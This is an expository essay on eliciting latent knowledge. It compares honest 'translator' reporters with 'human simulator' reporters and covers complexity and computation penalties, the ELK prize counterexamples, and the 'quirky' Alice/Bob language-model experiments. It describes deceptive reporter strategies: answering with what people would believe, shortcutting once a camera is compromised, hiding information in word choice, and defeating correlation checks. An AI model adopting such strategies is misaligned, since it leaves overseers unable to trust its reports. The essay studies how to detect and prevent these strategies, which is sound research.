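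Whoever wrote the labels evidently did the computing. One reply, which David Chalmers made in a more careful form, is that labels made for one game of chess don't carry over to others. This is like testing a probe on held-out examples, and it has the same weakness, since a general rule for writing the labels would carry over to other games.

Aaronson answers that a player using the waterfall would need an efficient way to turn a chess position into a starting state, and an efficient way to read a good move from the final state. For any reasonable encoding, he expects that these two steps would solve the chess problem by themselves, and that the waterfall would contribute nothing. More precisely, he conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs similar time and memory.

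Complexity theorists face the same problem when they compare two tasks. They call one task reducible to another if a machine that can look up answers to the second can solve the first. This is trivially true if the machine could solve the first task unaided, so they choose a machine that they believe is too weak for that. They often choose one whose working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. This practice supports the preference for weak probes, but whether a machine is too weak depends on the task. One with so little memory can still compute the exclusive-or of 1,000 bits or count gliders, because it needs to store only a running result and its position.

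### How much work does access save?

Applied to probes, Aaronson's test compares the cost of reaching the same accuracy with and without the activations:

work saved = cost of the best reader of the input − cost of the best reader of the input and the activations

Network A only copies its two input bits, so it saves no computation for any kind of reader, while Network B saves one exclusive-or operation.

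Suppose the predictor receives a starting grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells and computes the next 10,000 steps, and we want to know how many gliders there are at the end. A reader without the activations has to run the game itself, which takes 90 billion operations to look at every cell and its eight neighbours at each step, and then count the gliders. If it has the final grid, it only needs the 143 million comparisons for counting. By this measure, the predictor has done 99.8% of the work, although it has never represented a glider. Similarly, finding the people in the room among the atoms may take a great deal of computing, but far less than working out where the atoms will be.

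Whether an answer is "already present" is thus a matter of degree. The degree has to be measured by the number of steps, not its logarithm, because the logarithm would shrink this 600-fold saving to about nine bits. The 600-fold figure also assumes that a reader has to run the game step by step. A faster method would reduce the saving, and complexity theorists can rarely prove that no such method exists.

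Conditional V-information, the gain in a limited reader's predictions when it gets the activations as well as a baseline, makes a similar comparison the other way round. It fixes what the reader can compute and measures how much better its answers get. For the gliders, with the starting grid as the baseline, the result depends on the reader's budget. Leaving aside what a reader could guess, it looks like this:

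| Reader's budget in steps | Starting grid only | With the final grid | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ | can't count | can't count | none |
| 10⁹ | can't count | counts correctly | all the information |
| 10¹² | counts correctly | counts correctly | none |

An experimenter who tried only the smallest or the largest reader would conclude that the predictor contributed nothing. Measuring the work saved avoids this mistake, and it also counts Network B's contribution when the reader is an MLP that could have computed the exclusive-or itself. Researchers could approximate the work saved by comparing the smallest probe that reaches a given accuracy from the activations with the smallest that reaches it from the input.

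Neither comparison shows that the predictor uses the answer, and an untrained network may also save a reader some work. But the comparison does expose readers that have access to a model and make no real use of it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes such a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that a person would consider consistent with the observations. Its answers change whenever the predictor's state changes, so it seems to be reading something, but any other source of random numbers would work equally well.

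### Interpretations that merely fit

A forum post argues that a reporter can go wrong even if it translates honestly. The post treats the predictor as a collection of objects, and the reporter as a dictionary that matches each word to a part of the predictor. Training selects for a dictionary that makes the teacher's answers true. The intended dictionary matches "diamond" to the predictor's representation of diamonds, but another might match it to the representation of eggs and fit the answers just as well. If the teacher has made mistakes, a wrong dictionary can fit better than the intended one.

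Some of these dictionaries fit by coincidence, and more training answers will rule them out. Suppose the predictor has a million yes-or-no features that are as unrelated to the question as coin flips. Each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of fitting 10 training answers, so about 977 features fit. With 20 answers, only about one does. But if the reporter may also use the exclusive-or of any two features, it has about 500 billion more candidates, and about 477,000 of them fit all 20 answers. If it may combine five features, the teacher needs about 93 answers to bring the expected number of coincidental fits down to one. The teacher has to supply more answers when the reporter has more freedom to combine parts of the predictor, and an answer spread over the whole computation requires a lot of that freedom.

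Even with more answers, some bad dictionaries remain. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in a standard system of logic has some interpretation that makes them all true, and logicians know how to construct one. A reporter could therefore work out what the teacher would say, then use the predictor's activations to build a dictionary that makes those answers true. It would also pass on held-out questions, because it would agree with the teacher there too. Such a reporter is in effect a human simulator with a translation added afterwards. Causal tests have the same problem, because Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough map can match any network to any algorithm for its task.

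Gödel's theorem alone doesn't show that training would find such a reporter, and the post leaves that question to further research. Christiano and colleagues have a similar worry about human researchers. When a familiar concept is a very complicated function of a model's activations, a reporter can easily create the structure that the researchers hope to find.

The post recommends training the reporter on the work of experts who study networks part by part, so that it has to follow the predictor's structure. It also suggests tracing each concept from its first appearance in training. A reporter trained this way would copy the experts' mistakes, and the method assumes that experts can already interpret the parts.

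Aaronson's test would expose the reporter that builds its dictionary to order, because that reporter would work equally well with another network that had enough activations. But the test needs questions with known answers, and those are mostly the questions where reading the activations saves the least work. If the camera can see everyone in the room, it is easier to count them from the predicted video than from the atoms. Reading the atoms becomes worthwhile when someone is hiding behind a screen, but then the teacher doesn't know the right answer.

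## Does preferring readers that compute little give honest reporters?

If the predictor has already worked out that the diamond is gone, a direct translator only has to look that up, whereas a human simulator has to reason from the video using what a person believes about vaults, thieves and cameras. Penalising the reporter's computation should therefore favour the honest reporter, just as limiting a probe to weighted sums keeps it from computing the exclusive-or of two stored bits.

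Christiano and colleagues proposed several penalties of this kind and found a counterexample to each. They judge a penalty by its worst case, so it fails if it picks the wrong reporter for any plausible predictor, even an unlikely one. The counterexamples therefore don't show that the penalties would usually fail in practice.

### Why correct feedback isn't enough

A simpler plan is to reward correct answers and ignore how the reporter produces them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that this can't guarantee honesty. They describe the world as a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and add one node for an AI system's answer and one for its reward. The system has its own model of the same variables. An honest answer is the value that is most probable under this model, and a truthful answer is the actual value. An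 evaluator makes a best guess from the available evidence, then gives a reward of 1 to answers that match it and 0 to all others.

In one of their examples, the system has to say whether a piece of code is correct, and a human engineer is the evaluator. The training set contains only code that the engineer judges correctly, so a system that labels code by whether it works and one that labels it by what the engineer would say both get the full reward. The two systems give different labels to code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

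The main theorem generalises this example. Suppose the evaluator is always right during training but wrong in some other situation, and the training method can produce any system that earns the highest possible reward in training. The method may then produce a system that simulates the evaluator. The proof is that a system matching the evaluator in every situation earns as much in training as an honest system does, so the reward can't exclude it.

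A second theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can predict, every system that earns the highest reward is dishonest. Suppose the system can tell that a thief took the diamond behind a screen, and the evaluator misses 60% of such thefts. Answering "safe" then earns a reward 60% of the time, and "stolen" only 40%. If the evaluator instead misses 40% of these thefts and the system can't predict which, "stolen" still earns more, so random mistakes are much less harmful than systematic ones.

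Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the system divide the world into the same variables and that each question clearly refers to one of them. This excludes a predictor that tracks atoms and has no variable for people. They also assume that the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world, an assumption they call overly optimistic. Relaxing either assumption would probably make honesty harder to guarantee, so the result doesn't depend on pessimistic assumptions.

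But the main theorem depends heavily on the condition of indifference, which means that, for all the developers know, training could return either system. The theorem concludes that training could return the bad one, but it gives no probability for that outcome. The paper's abstract describes the result as covering every feedback strategy that depends only on behaviour. However, gradient descent may reliably favour one of two systems that earn the same reward, for instance the simpler one, and then the method isn't indifferent. Christiano and colleagues designed their penalties to create such a preference.

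### Penalising complexity

Training with a penalty minimises

total loss = loss on the training answers + λ × penalty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the training answers contain no mistakes, the translator and the simulator have the same loss on them, and the penalty alone decides between them. If people make systematic mistakes, the translator's advantage on the penalty has to make up for its worse fit.

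One could penalize a reporter's complexity, measured roughly by the sum of its squared weights. A simulator must contain a model of how people think the world works and a method for reasoning with it, while a translator only needs to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. Christiano and colleagues suggest widening this gap in complexity by training a separate reporter for a single question. A translator for "Is the diamond in the room?" needs only a few concepts, but a simulator still needs most of the human model to answer as a person would.

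However, the translator's task can grow with the predictor, while the size of the human model is fixed. In the Game of Life example, people see only how many cells are alive, and they explain changes in that number with a short list of objects, each with a size and a typical behaviour. A translator needs the exact pattern of cells for every object. A glider fits into nine cells, but an object that fills a 1,000 by 1,000 square may take up to a million bits to describe. The human rule for the object's behaviour hardly gets longer as the object grows. Beyond some size, the simulator is therefore simpler than the translator, so the penalty selects the simulator.

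A translator could avoid storing the pattern by searching for it. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that represents the world as quarks and a translator that describes diamond as a rare arrangement of quarks that is hard and sparkly and occurs in the Earth's mantle. The translator would then search the predictor for whatever fits this description. A few facts may be enough to single out diamonds, so the description can be much shorter than a full human model. But the search may take a long time, and it must not return "whatever people would take for a diamond", which fits the same facts. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether any simple restriction on the search would exclude that answer.

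### Penalising computation time

A limit on running time looks more promising, because the translator can reuse the hard inference the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to start from the video. The size of this advantage depends on the training questions.

Suppose a translator has to look at one in every thousand of the predictor's variables, at one step each, and running the human model once takes a billion steps. On an easy question the simulator runs the model once. To make a harder question, Christiano and colleagues suggest that a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then provide the correct answers. If this operator exploited one of 100 software vulnerabilities, an observer might never think of the right one. A simulator that always matches the operator's answers may have to check all 100, while the translator can read from the predictor which one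 the operator used. The table gives the number of steps per question:

| Variables in the predictor | Translator | Simulator, easy questions | Simulator, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁷ | 10⁹ | 10¹¹ |
| 10¹³ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ | 10¹¹ |
| 10¹⁶ | 10¹³ | 10⁹ | 10¹¹ |

With easy questions, the penalty favours the translator until the predictor has 10¹² variables, then favours the simulator. With hard questions, the switch happens at 10¹⁴ variables. The penalty continues to favour the translator only if the questions get harder at least as fast as the predictor grows.

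Such questions aren't easy to construct. If the operator combines five of the 100 vulnerabilities, there are about 75 million combinations, and a simulator that tried them all would need 7.5 × 10¹⁶ steps. But if each vulnerability leaves its own trace in the video, the simulator can check them one at a time and again needs only 100 runs. Encryption makes inference hard, but it usually defeats the predictor too, and then the translator has nothing to look up. A useful question must be hard to answer from the video, the predictor must already have worked out the answer, and people must know the right answer. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that a clever dataset would meet these conditions, and they consider this counterexample the least discouraging they had found by then.

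### Penalising late variables

The simulator also needs the finished video, which the predictor computes last. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has settled where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose charging a reporter for all the computation behind its answer:

penalty = the predictor's work up to the activations that the reporter reads + the reporter's own work

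The penalty must also cover the reporter's own computation, because otherwise a reporter could read only the raw input and repeat the predictor's calculations without being penalized.

Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond at second 10, and the screen rips at second 60. The translator can stop at second 10, but the simulator has to follow the video to second 60 to determine whether people will notice the theft.

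A third kind of reporter can beat both. It translates like the honest one, but it also answers "safe" as soon as it can show that people will believe the diamond is safe. For example, a careful thief might first gain complete control of the camera, and steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the thief controls the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will steal it.

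Suppose the predictor needs a trillion steps for each second it simulates, the translation takes 0.01 trillion, and looking for the shortcut takes 0.1 trillion. In one training case the screen rips as described. In another, the thief controls the camera from second 5 but gives up at second 10, so people are right to believe that the diamond is safe. These are the costs in trillions of steps:

| Training case | Translator | Simulator | Translator with the shortcut |
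|---|---|---|---|
| Screen rips at second 60 | 10.0 | 60.0 | 10.1 |
| Thief gives up at second 10 | 10.0 | 60.0 | 5.1 |
| Average | 10.0 | 60.0 | 7.6 |

All three reporters give the right answers in training, and the one with the shortcut computes the least. If a later thief controls the camera from second 5 and actually takes the diamond at second 10, this reporter has already answered "safe". The penalty has eliminated the pure simulator but selected a reporter that fails in the same situation as the simulator does.

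This outcome is still better than getting a pure simulator, because the selected reporter contains a direct translator. Christiano and colleagues hoped that people could extract the translator and discard the shortcuts. They thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for the typical bad reporter to combine a direct translator with shortcuts.

### Comparing predictors and comparing answers

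Two further proposals don't directly measure how much the reporter computes. One is to penalise reporters during training if they work with many predictors. A translator fits only one predictor, so one that tests whether variables 38 and 187 are equal will produce nonsense on a predictor that stores something else in those variables. A simulator needs only the video, so it works with any predictor that produces one.

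A simulator can escape this penalty by checking a few of the predictor's variables and giving nonsense answers if they don't have the expected values. This requires storing or recomputing what the predictor should look like, which takes a lot of memory or computation for a complicated predictor but little for one that applies the same few rules to an enormous number of cells or atoms. So a reporter that stops working when its network changes may not be translating that network.

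The other proposal is to look for odd patterns across many answers. Suppose that before seeing an outcome, people think there is a 1% chance that the vault stops a thief and a 1% chance that the camera is tampered with. The predictor has learned that a harmless-looking action raises the chance of tampering to 49%. After this action, the diamond looks safe about half the time. People wouldn't know why and would find the two explanations equally likely, so the simulator reports tampering in about 25% of all cases and a successful defence in another 25%, but almost never both. If the two were independent, it would report both in about 6% of cases. The translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a defence in 1% and both in about 0.5%, as independence predicts. A penalty on unexplained negative correlations would favour the translator here.

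A bad reporter could defeat the check by adjusting its answers to remove the correlation. To do this, it would have to find where people's expectations are wrong, which could require running the predictor on many inputs. But it might find the same errors with far less computation by using a model only twice as large as the human one. Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some way to cheat, though they call their argument far from watertight.

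### The predictor as a source of random numbers

Several of the 197 proposals in a prize contest run by the Alignment Research Center rewarded reporters whose answers change with what is really happening. When two situations produce the same video, the human simulator must give the same answer to both, but the translator can tell them apart. Rewarding answers that depend on the predictor's activations as well as on the video therefore seems sensible.

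The counterexample is a reporter that uses the activations as a random seed to pick one of the possibilities a person would consider after watching the video. Suppose that person would think there is a 10% chance that someone has stolen the diamond. The reporter scrambles the activations into a number between 0 and 1 and answers "stolen" if the number is below 0.1.

If thieves really took the diamond in 1% of the cases with this video, the translator's answers have an entropy of 0.08 bits and the random reporter's have 0.47 bits. Rewarding variable answers would therefore favor the random reporter, even though it catches only one theft in ten. The activations fully determine its answers, so the answers share 0.47 bits of mutual information with the activations, but they share none with the diamond's fate. Swapping in activations from another input with the same video would often change the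 answer, so this reporter also passes a control that shuffles activations between inputs. On training questions where people are certain, there is only one possibility to pick, so the reporter makes no mistakes.

Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI system with limited computation do a task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. Scrambled numbers would not help such a system much. But a reporter can hide useful information in its choice of words, or in answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. The contest's organisers awarded prizes to proposals that closed the simplest of these channels, because defeating those proposals required additional pessimistic assumptions.

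Some proposals counted the activations that a reporter reads. If the reporter can choose which ones to read as it goes along, it may need fewer to determine what people will believe than to determine what is true, as with the careful thief. Requiring it to read the same few activations every time prevents this, but could also make the translator fail. For example, a predictor might store claims about the world in a running list, where each fact's position depends on when the predictor discovered it, so the same fact may be in different activations each time.

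Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* considers a test in which the reporter must alter the predictor so that it reasons as if, say, the diamond were gone, and then answer further questions consistently without being told what it changed. A bad reporter can pass this test by writing a note about the change into one part of the predictor, reading the note back later and simulating a person who has been told the same thing. Demski points out that this strategy looks suspicious because the reporter always reads from the same place, whatever the question, but leaves open whether a better test could use this clue.

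The contest's organisers argue that searching the reporter for a model of human thinking and penalising it directly could fail, because the reporter could contain the model in scrambled form. Unscrambling it could be harder than building a new human model from scratch, so the search would find nothing. The scrambled model might still be simpler and faster than a translator for a very large predictor.

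### Looking up the wrong answer

The hope behind these penalties treats two distinctions as one. A reporter can read out an answer or compute it, and the answer can be about the world or about what people would believe. All four combinations are possible:

| | Answers with what is true according to the predictor | Answers with what a person would believe |
|---|---|---|
| **Reads out** | Looks up a stored "the diamond is gone" | Looks up a stored forecast that the owner will think it is safe |
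| **Computes** | Finds the gliders in a predicted grid of cells | Reasons from the video as a person would |

A reporter can look up a person's belief whenever the predictor has stored a forecast of it. Storing one helps a predictor forecast what people do, since whether the owner calls the police, for example, depends on what the owner believes. If the belief lies along one direction in the activations, a linear probe can read it out as easily as it reads out the truth. On training questions that people answer correctly, the directions for belief and truth fit equally well. A penalty on computation can't separate them, and if the predictor stores the truth in a more complicated form than the belief, the penalty favours the probe that reports the belief.

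Christiano and colleagues knew that a reporter might reuse the predictor's model of people, but they concentrated on reporters that build their own, because hiding the predictor's model wouldn't stop a reporter from simulating people by itself. This focus makes sense when looking for a method that works in the worst case. For probes on current language models, the stored forecast seems the more immediate risk. These models have learned a great deal about what people say and believe, and a small probe can read a direction even though it can't simulate a person.

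A reporter can also be honest and compute a great deal, such as one that finds people among atoms. In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski argues that people can trust a reporter's claim about X if the claim correlates strongly enough with X, and that the correlation has to persist once the system is in use. This condition doesn't depend on whether the predictor or the reporter did the computing. Demski also notes that the reporter only needs to know what the predictor knows, but finds it unclear how to translate that knowledge without adding conclusions the predictor never drew.

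Letting the reporter compute more is still risky. A reporter powerful enough to find people among atoms is probably powerful enough to simulate a person, so allowing the honest kind of computing also allows the misleading kind. The distinction between reading out and computing also matters when someone wants to know what the predictor itself had worked out, for instance to judge whether a system deceived its users. If the reporter reaches the right answer on its own, that answer doesn't show whether the predictor had reached it too.

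### Models trained to give Bob wrong answers

Experiments have tested part of this hope on language models trained to give false answers in some contexts. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, the rule for Bob is to accept a sum if its first digit is one too high, so the model should accept 12 + 34 = 56 and reject 12 + 34 = 46.

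They trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts to predict the correct labels, then applied the probes to Bob's prompts. A probe that had learned to detect the truth should still give correct answers there, while one that had learned to detect the model's upcoming output should repeat Bob's mistakes. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, and measured success by how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling that score recovered. The ceiling comes from a probe trained on the correct labels for Alice's prompts, and the floor from one trained on the false labels for Bob's.

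The best method compared the activations for a statement marked true with those for the same statement marked false, and it recovered 89% of the gap. It recovered 75% when trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. That is a score of just under 0.8, given an average floor of 0.53 and ceiling of 0.87. The result varied by subject. It was 88% for multiplication and 81% for addition, but only 49% for subtraction and 40% for SciQ, a dataset of science questions.

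Most of the missing share comes from the difficulty of finding the right direction without correct labels for Bob's prompts. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on those prompts with the correct labels, it recovered 98%, so the activations contained the truth in a linear form even when the model's output was false. In real use, people wouldn't have those labels.

Probes on middle layers transferred well from Alice to Bob, but probes on later layers transferred less predictably. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using only Alice's prompts to score the layers, then choosing the earliest layer whose score above chance is at least 95% of the best layer's. This rule resembles the penalty on late variables and helps here for a similar reason, since the last layers are closest to the output that the probe should ignore.

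They also tried to detect untrustworthy outputs without predicting the right answer. A detector learned the usual pattern of probe scores across layers on Alice's easy questions and flagged unusual patterns. Given one hard question of Bob's and one of Alice's, it ranked Bob's as more unusual 95% of the time. Such a detector could warn people that something is wrong even without an honest reporter.

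The experiment is easier than the diamond problem in one respect. A probe that followed Bob's rule would get many of Alice's training questions wrong, so training excludes it. Training wouldn't exclude a human simulator, because it fits every training answer that people get right. The results show that a probe can separate the truth from the model's output, but they don't test whether it can separate the truth from what people believe. Fine-tuning also changed the models only slightly, and the truth may be easier to find in a model that has just learned to answer correctly for Alice than in one that has always given false answers.

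The study used only linear probes, so it can't show whether limiting a probe's computation makes it more honest. The training data and the method still made a large difference. Contrast-consistent search finds a direction without labels by requiring opposite answers to a statement and its negation. On Bob's hard questions, it recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all questions, including Bob's.
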